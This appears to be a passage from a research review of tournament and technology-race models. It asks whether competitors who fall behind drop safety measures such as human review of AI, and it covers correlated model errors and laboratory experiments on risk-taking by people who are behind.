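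Changing the AI's success rate changes who gambles:

| Chance that unreviewed AI succeeds | Average effect in points | Leader drops review | Follower drops review | Follower wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.0 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 60% | −0.8 | 79% | 53% | 32% |
| 80% | +5.6 | 95% | 24% | 19% |
| 90% | +8.8 | 99% | 11% | 10% |

When AI is more reliable, the follower mostly keeps review and waits for the leader's AI to fail. At a success rate of 80%, a follower facing a leader without review wins 20% of the time if it keeps its own review and 16% if it drops it. Waiting makes sense only for a competitor that cares solely about rank. If each point is also worth 1% of the prize, the 5.6 points that dropping review adds on average are enough to make both sides drop it every time, whether they are ahead or behind.

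### When failure also costs the competitor

Suppose now that winning is worth 100, and that either competitor must pay a private loss, such as a fine or the cost of repairs, if it drops review and its AI fails. With the original success rate of 60%, the equilibrium becomes:

| Private loss on failure | Leader drops review | Follower drops review | Follower wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 53% | 32% |
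| 25 | 66% | 66% | 33% |
| 50 | 53% | 79% | 37% |
| Between 90 and 150 | Never | Always | 60% |
| Above 150 | Never | Never | 0% |

As the potential loss from dropping human review grows, the leader stops dropping it before the follower does because the leader has less to gain. If the follower has dropped review, doing the same raises the leader's chance of winning by 36 percentage points. With winning valued at 100, that gain justifies an expected loss of up to 36, such as a 40% chance of losing 90. If the leader keeps review, the follower gains 60 points by dropping it, so it continues to do so until the loss, at the same 40% chance, reaches 150.

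In this game, the leader is careful and the follower reckless, as the claim predicts, only when the loss from failure is between 0.9 and 1.5 times the value of winning. If the public bears half the damage, the follower stops being reckless only when the total damage reaches 300.

### When rivals make the same mistakes

Now suppose there is no private loss, but both competitors use the same AI model, which succeeds or fails for both at once. If both drop review, their gambles are perfectly correlated and the follower cannot win, so the 24% in the first table becomes zero. In equilibrium, the leader drops review 60% of the time and the follower 40%, and the follower wins 24% of contests instead of 32%.

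Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can hurt competitors even when the algorithm is good. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the second candidate on the algorithm's list, whereas its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the rankings, the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet leave both worse off than if both had used human evaluators.

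The total loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on it for a hiring market of this kind and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. But both papers measure the quality of the people hired. In a contest for rank, a follower can lose its chance of overtaking the leader even if the total loss is zero.

A follower may not avoid this by buying a different model, because different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that models'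 errors on a mixture of tests had an average correlation of 0.53 within a provider's family of models and 0.46 across families. Chen also gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though that is only 17 problems.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the 0.77 probably comes from how Spiro defines an error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. Each question has the same outcome for all three models, so two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

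Some pairs of models seem to fail independently. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the average correlation within a group of other models was 0.90. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave, because using different providers is a weak guarantee that models will make different errors.

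*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can also agree simply because some questions are harder than others. Two unrelated models may both fail on the hard ones. This matters to researchers measuring how similar two models are, but it doesn't help a follower whose work contains the same hard cases as the leader's. A different model would fail in the same places, so the follower would have to take on different work.

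If the correlation of 0.46 that Chen found across families applied to the game, a follower that bought from a different provider would win about 28% of the time. That is a little under halfway from the 24% it gets with the leader's model to the 32% it would get with a fully independent one. The follower might accept a worse model to get this independence, because an independent model that succeeded only 37.5% of the time would give it the same 24% chance as sharing the leader's model, which succeeds 60% of the time. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) studies a related game between producers who use generative AI tools. Kim and colleagues summarise its result as showing that a noisier or different model can be a better choice than the most accurate one.

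Two companies that use the same model will not fail at exactly the same moments, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and because the companies give it different instructions and data. Laboratory tests give every model identical questions, so shared errors are more likely in those tests than between two software companies with different products. Two funds that ask the same model about the same shares on the same morning are much closer to the laboratory case. If the trailing fund drops review, it may take the same unusual positions that the leader already holds.

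## Models of technology races with a leader, a follower and a shared danger

A fund manager whose unreviewed trades go wrong falls further behind, but the other funds are unaffected. A country that rushes out a dangerous technology might cause a disaster that ruins its rivals as well as itself. Economists and political scientists have modeled races with this shared danger. Their models add to the tournament the assumptions that cutting safety makes a competitor faster or more capable and that a disaster harms everyone.

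The shared disaster weakens the follower's motive to gamble, because a failed gamble may be much worse than losing. The difference depends on enmity, which is how bad a competitor finds a rival's victory. Several of the models measure enmity from 0, where the competitor doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's victory as bad as the disaster.

In most of these models, competitors who give up safety gain speed or performance, not a wider spread of results. Leaders can want speed too, as the example of the two funds showed. The models also assume that competitors know the odds, so they don't cover firms that fall behind and drop review because they are badly run.

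### A race without luck

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described a race to develop AI in which the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, treat that race as a special case of their own model. Each of two competitors has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety. The winner deploys its technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

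Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus enmity. If enmity is 0.9, a follower that loses to a perfectly safe leader gets 0.1. It would rather win with a safety of 0.11, so it is willing to cut its own safety to about a tenth of the leader's. The leader keeps as much safety as it can while staying ahead of a follower that does this. When each knows the other's capability, the result is:

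leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

follower's safety = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

where the gap is the difference in capability. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses a safety of 0.33 and the follower 0.03, and the chance of disaster is 67%. If enmity were 0.5, they would choose 0.6 and 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 40%.

The follower is less careful than the leader whenever there is any enmity between them, as the claim predicts. But the follower never wins, and only the winner's technology can fail, so the leader is the only direct source of danger. The follower affects the danger indirectly, because its willingness to cut corners stops the leader from being more careful.

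Sharing the prize would make this race safer. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the winner has to give the loser 0.2. With enmity of 0.9, a winner that avoids disaster keeps 0.8 and the loser gets 0.3, so the follower will cut its safety only to three eighths of the leader's. With a gap of 0.3, the leader can then raise its safety from 0.33 to 0.48, and the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 52%. But the loser would have to trust the winner to hand over the share, and a country that has just gained a decisive military advantage might refuse.

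### Luck and secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect who wins. A competitor whose performance exceeds the other's by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m·d)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 73% chance when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety raises the chance of winning by more.

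The following figures, worked out from the model's payoffs, assume a decisiveness of 10, enmity of 0.9 and competitors who know each other's capability:

| Gap | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Follower wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 28% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 11% | 18% |

The race becomes safer as the gap widens, but only because the leader takes fewer risks. The follower is about as careless when it is far behind as when the two are level. Safety matters to the follower only if it wins, and performance matters only because it improves the chance of winning, so a slim chance of winning reduces the value of both.

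In some races, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that such races are more dangerous, since each competitor bears all the disadvantages of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Competitors are generally less careful in these races, but if capabilities are secret and enmity is below its maximum, the weakest become more careful because their mistakes can cause a disaster even when they lose. Moderately strong competitors then take the most risk.

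When competitors know only their own capability, weak ones expect to be behind and so take less care than strong ones. If luck plays no part, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 plus enmity. With enmity of 0.9, a leader whose capability is 1 chooses a safety level of 0.53, however capable its rival is. If capabilities become public, the leader raises its safety level to 1 when its rival's capability is 0.1, but cuts it to 0.11 when its rival's capability is 0.9.

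Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that it increases the danger when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it does so only if the race is also decisive. In their example with enmity of 0.9, secrecy is more dangerous than openness when decisiveness is below about 6.

The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A leader can evidently behave like a follower if it misjudges its position. But the example concerns how many missiles the United States built, so it is weak evidence about how much safety anyone gave up to build them.

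### A follower that can wait

Competitors in these models choose once. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, let them wait until they understand the technology better. Two states move at random through three levels of knowledge. In each round, a state can deploy a version of the technology or hold back:

- At level 1, it can deploy only a weak version, which it doesn't understand well.
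- At level 2, it can deploy a strong version that it doesn't understand well, or a weak version that it can now make safer.
- At level 3, it can win without any danger.

Below level 3, an attempt may win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. If the two states deploy versions of different strength, the stronger one takes effect first. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if either state causes a disaster. The enmity, e, is always below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

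Consider a follower at level 1 that expects to lose if it waits. If it deploys the weak version and wins, it gains e. If it causes a disaster, it loses a further 1 − e. Write w for the chance that the attempt wins and d for the chance that it causes a disaster. Leaving aside the chance of catching up later, the follower deploys when

w × e > d × (1 − e)

In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a disaster (d) is 11% and the weak version's chance of winning (w) is at most 4%. If w is 4%, the follower deploys when enmity is above about 0.73, so a state with enmity of 0.8 would accept the risk. If w were only 1%, enmity would have to be above about 0.92.

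A follower that catches up has better options. At level 2, the same weak version has a 14% chance of winning and only a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The state can also expect to win about half the time if both wait, so it has less reason to rush. Under these conditions, the model gives three outcomes:

| Enmity | What the follower does | Effect of catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.13 | Waits until someone can win safely | None, as there is no danger |
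| From about 0.13 to about 0.7 | Waits until it catches up, then deploys the safer weak version | Danger rises |
| Above about 0.7 | Deploys the weak version at once | Danger falls |

Stafford and colleagues conclude that a follower cuts corners only if enmity is high and it has a realistic chance of winning, and otherwise gives up or waits. In the basic model, the race ends when a state reaches level 3, so a follower that still has a chance is never more than one level behind. Its chance depends on how well the weak version works, not on the size of the gap. In an extension where even level 3 is dangerous, the race can continue with one state two levels behind. This two-level gap is the most dangerous position if enmity is high and the weak version works well. Otherwise, it is the safest.

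This race model is the closest to the original claim, because a follower accepts a risk that it would refuse if it were level with the leader. The leader may respond by taking more risk too, since winning quickly prevents the follower from causing a disaster. The leader loses that motive when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The other main results still hold, because the follower already considered only the harm to itself.

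Lower enmity never increases the danger in the best equilibrium. Outsiders might also reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against relying on such help, and suggest that building trust between the rivals may work better. Partial help could be the worst option, because it could turn a follower with no chance into one willing to gamble.

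### When safety research increases the danger

Making a dangerous technology safer can lead competitors to use it sooner. In another of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3, with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. If the most powerful version that each can deploy has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both hold back, and they deploy the safer weak version only if both are at level 2. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version immediately.

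If safety research cuts the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16%, the model implies that the chance of the race ending in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Even if the risk of each attempt fell to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the race would still end in disaster about 5% of the time.

Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is higher, because the competitors are already using their most dangerous versions. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes delay sharing a safety improvement until it is large, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. The example assumes that the competitors coordinate on the safest equilibrium available. If they would deploy the powerful version anyway, making it safer reduces the danger.

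### Sharing knowledge with the follower

The leader might also offer the follower knowledge in return for not racing, as Stafford and Trager (2022) propose in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology if they commit not to build nuclear weapons.

In their model, two states do AI research, which brings small benefits along the way and eventually a breakthrough that ends the race. Research by either side can cause accidents that harm both. Under the pact, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both race from then on. The follower gets knowledge without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and fewer accidents happen because only one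 state is doing research.

Paying the follower not to race would be less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the follower could no longer threaten to race, so the leader would stop paying. If the leader paid everything at the start, the follower could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge leaves the follower able to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

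If ordinary discoveries are valuable and the breakthrough matters a great deal, the pact works only when the gap between leader and follower is the right size. In one example, the follower must be exactly two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the follower is three or more behind, the leader doesn't fear it enough to share. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind drops out without a pact.

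The nuclear precedent offers some support. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons and only nine have, though they attribute this partly to the protection some countries receive from nuclear-armed allies. An AI pact might be harder to check, but they argue that it could survive imperfect monitoring because large-scale cheating would require hiring and equipment that a rival could probably see.

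### A leader that slows down and a follower that races

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh) examined when competing firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero to a fixed maximum. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate below that maximum. While the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, regardless of the other firm's capability. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

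In one possible equilibrium, both firms always race at full speed. In the other, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower races until it catches up. The leader advances to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level and the threshold has caught up with them, both advance at the same rate as the threshold. If the threshold is too far behind, the leader never pauses.

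Which equilibrium is possible depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would have the same value as it actually has. Here α is the rate at which a firm's profits rise with its own capability, β is the rate at which they fall with its rival's capability, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
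- From there up to (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are possible.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is possible but racing is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. If the follower will race regardless, a leader that slows until the firms are level and then races again loses about 1.5% of its payoff.

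The follower races in both equilibria, but this endangers nobody until it catches up, because danger arises only at the frontier. The follower also has a reason to hurry that doesn't involve gambling, because a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait. An outsider would see a cautious leader and a hurrying follower, as the claim predicts, even though the follower would be adding no risk.

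Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival notices. Take the example above, but with a constant hazard above the threshold, and measure time in units of how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Pacing can then be sustained if the rival notices within 0.61 units when the hazard is 0.9, but only within 0.09 units when the hazard is 0.6. This implies that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before they deploy it. Fudenberg and Koh mention that one way to do this is to have an outside evaluator, such as METR, work inside the company.

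Faster information can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that advance at equal speed and cannot restart once they stop. If news that a rival has stopped arrives late, each firm wants the other to stop first, and if the news is very slow, both may continue until disaster strikes. Faster news encourages a firm to stop, because its rival will soon see this and can stop too. But it also means that a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. When firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, slightly faster news can make early stopping impossible, and even faster news can make it possible again.

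Emery-Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh about openness in close, decisive races because the competitors in their model choose safety only once. A firm that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up, and the threat of punishment can keep both slow.

### Races in which nobody has to be behind

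Competition can also increase danger when nobody falls behind. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry spends more of a fixed pool of resources on speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. In their model, remedies such as mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor help in some circumstances.

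Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives identical labs a choice of how much computing power to put into making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each of N labs also counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed creates. A lab therefore accepts a further month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, the rate of catastrophe added up over time, by at least

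N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With Gan's values for three labs, this comes to about 8.3% a month. A common rule that set one speed for all of them would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

In this example, racing labs complete the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and chose κ to reproduce the assumed racing speed, so these figures are not forecasts. They do show how much of the race could come from competition for the prize in a model where no lab is ever behind.

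It also allows a comparison of remedies:

| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Labs split half the prize equally, whoever wins | 49% |
| Each lab counts all the danger that its own speed creates | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on arriving early | 12% |
| One rule sets the speed of every lab | 6% |

The figure for splitting the prize follows from Gan's formula, in which sharing half the prize equally has the same effect as making the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates. The next line shows what a perfect liability system would achieve. A lab destroyed by a catastrophe can't pay damages, so a real system would need to charge labs for the risk in advance.

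Gan also finds that labs would slow to the speed of the common rule if they published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private. A single lab that slows down achieves much less, since its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

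### Why the models disagree about the follower

The models differ most over what a follower does when it is far behind. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, it stays careless, while in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's it usually waits. This is because the models make different assumptions about when carelessness can do harm. In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner's technology can fail, so a careless competitor that loses harms nobody. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, an attempt can cause a disaster even if it had almost no chance of winning, which gives a follower with little hope of winning a reason to hold back.

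Whether the follower keeps working depends on what the work brings in besides the chance of winning. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater capability raises profits immediately and development has no direct cost, so a follower has no reason to stop. In Stafford and Trager's model, research is expensive, and a distant follower continues only if the returns from ordinary discoveries cover the cost. An AI company that earns money from a second-best system fits the first model more closely than does a state that wants only a decisive weapon.

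The models also differ on whether a race becomes safer when the follower catches up. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, greater capability makes the follower a stronger rival, and the leader cuts safety in response. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, knowledge also makes a given version of the technology less dangerous, so a desperate follower that learns more can become safer. Helping a follower would therefore do more good if it improved the follower's understanding of safety as well as its performance.

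For AI, the danger posed by a follower that drops oversight depends on whether a weaker system can cause a disaster. If only the most advanced systems are dangerous, the follower endangers no one else until it reaches the frontier. But Stafford and colleagues give the example of a military AI adviser that wrongly concludes that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first. A system well behind a rival state's could make that mistake.

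## Experiments on people and language models that are losing

Predictions about the follower differ between race models because the models assume different payoffs. In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs and observe what people choose. They can also have chance determine who falls behind, so that the followers are not simply the competitors who were careless to begin with.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

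The experiment closest to the claim about AI comes from Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 experimental currency units (ECU) more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 ECU (£2), and tied players shared it.

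Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time ended with a risk of 30%. Players could see both sides' progress and last moves, and how much risk they had built up.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. It supported neither of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum risk of 90%, although the first hypothesis was that the 90% group would play Safe more often. Contrary to the second hypothesis, a person's choice in a separate lottery task did not predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

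The first failure is surprising given the stakes. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Unsafe could each expect to earn 27 ECU at a maximum risk of 60%, but only 7 at 90%. Two who always chose Safe could each expect 59. People evidently did not weigh the risk very closely. They did choose Unsafe more often in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, at 64% of the time, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in the analysis that adjusts for nationality and other characteristics.

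The result about falling behind is exploratory: Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it after seeing the registered tests fail. They estimated how a player's lead, measured in steps, changes the odds of choosing Unsafe. In the full model, which accounts for the player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.296 per step ahead (p = 0.048, just inside the usual threshold of 0.05). At that rate, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it 57% of the time when one step behind. Without the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113). A different model, which they had registered in advance to test the effect of risk preferences, gives −0.286 (p = 0.064).

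All three figures describe only what people did after a round in which both had chosen Safe. The coefficients of the first model imply a different effect after other rounds:

| What happened in the last round | Effect of each step ahead on the log-odds of Unsafe | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind, if it is 50% when level |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | 57% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | 52% |
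| Only the player chose Unsafe | +0.170 | 46% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | 45% |

A player's own Unsafe choice adds 0.466 to the coefficient (p = 0.011), which reverses its sign. After choosing Unsafe, people who were behind were somewhat less likely to choose it again than people who were ahead. Since players chose Unsafe in more than half of all rounds, the first row probably describes a minority of rounds. The coefficient is also positive (0.106) in a simpler model that averages over all four situations, but it is not significant at the 0.05 level.

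That average could hide a real effect of falling behind. Unsafe development is faster, so people who like it get ahead and keep choosing it. The leaders therefore include many people who would have played Unsafe from any position. Fernández Domingos and Han try to correct for this with the first-round choice, but they warn that their estimates don't isolate cause and effect, so the word "drives" in their title is stronger than the analysis supports.

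The rival's last move predicts behaviour much better than position does. Its coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. A player would have to be about two steps behind for position to matter as much, and a gap that wide opens only after four rounds in which one player chooses Unsafe and the other chooses Safe. The player might be copying the rival, retaliating, or trying not to lose ground, and a leader could do any of these as easily as a player who is behind. The experiment's best-supported result is therefore that unsafe choices spread from one competitor to the other.

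### Why this race is not quite a gamble

An Unsafe move always advances a player exactly 1.5 steps, so it makes the player faster without making progress less predictable. A player who is behind and chooses it is hurrying, not betting on a lucky result, so the experiment can't show whether people who are behind want more variance.

The setback also can affect only players who win or tie. A player who is certain to lose can therefore choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 ECU without risk. For a leader who is certain to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one more Unsafe round earns the same 1.4 ECU but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing a prize of 100. Even players with no interest in catching up would therefore have reason to play Unsafe when hopelessly behind and Safe when securely ahead.

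At the highest risk level, the player who is behind can expect to earn more than the winner. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies the rival. The second player stays half a step behind and never faces the setback. Over nine rounds, the loser can expect about 17 ECU and the winner about 12, because the winner has a 90% chance of losing everything.

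Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume, in their basic race model, that only the winner's technology can fail. That assumption does not fit a company whose unreviewed AI deletes a customer's database, since the company pays for the damage whether it is in first or second place. The experiment also leaves out harm to the rival and to the public. A closer test would give players an unsafe option that brings uncertain progress and could set them back at any rank.

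### Followers offered a long shot

Lee and Wang tested their model with a contest that includes a true gamble. Pairs of students at National Taiwan University played 24 rounds, each with three games of matching pennies, a guessing game that each player wins about half the time. Before every round, each player chose how to score it. The safe method gave 1 point per game won, or 1.5 points on average. The long shot gave 9 points for winning all three games and nothing otherwise. A one-in-eight chance of 9 points averages 1.125 points (Lee and Wang give 1.25), so the long shot lowered a player's expected score but more than tripled the spread of possible scores. The winner received about $13.50 and the loser only a fee for turning up.

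With this design, researchers can calculate the best choice at each score. A player who is 4 points behind before the last round can't win with the safe method but has a 12.5% chance with the long shot. A player only 1 or 2 points behind should keep to the safe method, because its better average matters more.

Lee and Wang analysed the choices of 96 students. In the last eight rounds, being behind raised the chance of taking the long shot by 56 percentage points. The long shot usually scores nothing, so students could have fallen behind because they gambled. However, Lee and Wang found that trailing predicted later long shots, while earlier long shots did not significantly predict trailing.

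Followers were much slower to gamble than they should have been under the theory. When a long shot was their best choice, they took it about 38% of the time in the first eight rounds, 43% in the next eight and 69% in the last eight. Early mistakes did little harm because many rounds remained, and the players may also have been learning. Still, followers gambled most when they knew the end was near. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race never knew which round would be the last, and neither do companies developing AI, so the large effect in Lee and Wang's final rounds may overstate how readily such companies would gamble.

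Followers who were certain to lose even if the long shot succeeded still took it far more often than players for whom the safe method was best. Lee and Wang suggest that people care about the margin as well as the prize. In theory, a leader with a large but not yet decisive lead should sometimes gamble for a score that the follower cannot reach. Leaders in those situations chose the safe method 95% of the time, which a concern for the margin would also explain.

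People's general taste for risk, measured in a separate test, mattered only among leaders for whom both methods were equally good. Fernández Domingos and Han likewise found that taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices. Both results fit the tournament model, which does not require competitors to be especially fond of risk.

### Rank with and without a prize

Investment experiments come closer to the example of the two funds, and they also show how people behave when their rank doesn't affect their pay. In *Rank matters*, Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014) put 180 students at the University of Gothenburg into groups of ten and had each student invest over twelve periods. The assets all had an average return of zero. One was a long shot that lost 15 tokens per share five times out of six and gained 75 the other time. Another did the reverse, gaining 15 five times out of six and losing 75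 the other time. A third gained or lost 20 with equal chances.

The researchers paid one group of students by rank, with prizes for the top five only. They paid two other groups for their own earnings and showed the ranking to only one of them. Among students paid by rank, the one in last place put 23 percentage points more of the portfolio into long shots than the one in first place. The difference was 18 points among those who saw the ranking but weren't paid by it, and was not significant among those who saw no ranking.

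The long shot and its mirror image have the same spread, so the followers' taste for long shots was not simply a taste for more variance. They wanted a chance of a large gain, while the leaders preferred a likely small one and accepted the danger of a large loss. The simplest version of Dijk and colleagues' estimates implies these holdings for students paid by rank:

| Position | Periods | Share in long shots | Share in the mirror image |
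|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 9 | 5% | 61% |
| Last | 1 to 9 | 31% | 38% |
| First | 10 to 12 | 8% | 64% |
| Last | 10 to 12 | 39% | 27% |

Even the student in last place held more of the mirror image than of the long shot until the final three periods, though the estimate of this late change is imprecise.

Dropping human review of AI decisions usually brings a small saving and occasionally leads to an expensive mistake. This seems to resemble the kind of risk that leaders liked most in Dijk and colleagues' experiment. A follower who is only slightly behind might also want it, since a small gain would be enough to overtake the leader. But a follower who needs a large gain would have to find it somewhere else, for example by letting an AI system pursue an untested product.

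Students could also choose whether one die roll decided the result for everyone who held an asset or each holder had a separate roll. In theory a follower should prefer a separate roll, because a result shared with the leader can't close the gap. Dijk and colleagues found no sign that followers did. Nieken and Sliwka's subjects did respond to correlation, but they faced one rival and two options, while the students faced nine rivals and six assets.

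*Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when the researchers paid them by rank or merely showed them a ranking. The students, unlike those in Gothenburg, reacted only when rank affected their pay. In a 2016 draft covering 204 professionals, Kirchler and colleagues attributed the effect of anonymous rankings to the professionals' wish to think well of themselves.

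If rankings alone have this effect, removing bonuses for finishing first will not stop followers from gambling as long as they can see their rank. Dijk and colleagues make this point about fund managers' contracts. An effect of rankings alone would also mean that a competitor may gamble when, under the tournament model, it has no financial reason to.

*Winners and losers in investment competition*, an experiment published in 2024, reports that people made their portfolios riskier when their rank was low, and also after it had fallen, whatever it had been before. This suggests that a leader whose advantage is shrinking might start to take risks while still ahead.

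### Risk-taking when nobody is behind

Contests can also make people gamble before anyone has fallen behind. In *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), 192 students at the University of Stavanger played fifteen rounds. Each contestant began every round with 100 units and could bet any part of them on a lottery that had a 20% chance of returning four times the stake (ten times in one group) and otherwise returned nothing. The contestant with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize.

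The best strategy is to bet nothing. With four contestants, someone who bets less than the other three wins whenever all three lose their bets, which happens 51% of the time. Yet about 70% of all choices were bets, and the amounts depended on how competitive the contest felt. These are the results for the groups whose lottery paid four times the stake:

| Contestants | Told the winner's total after each round | Average bet | Choices to bet nothing |
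|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17.8 | 63% |
| 4 | No | 36.7 | 28% |
| 4 | Yes | 50.5 | 20% |

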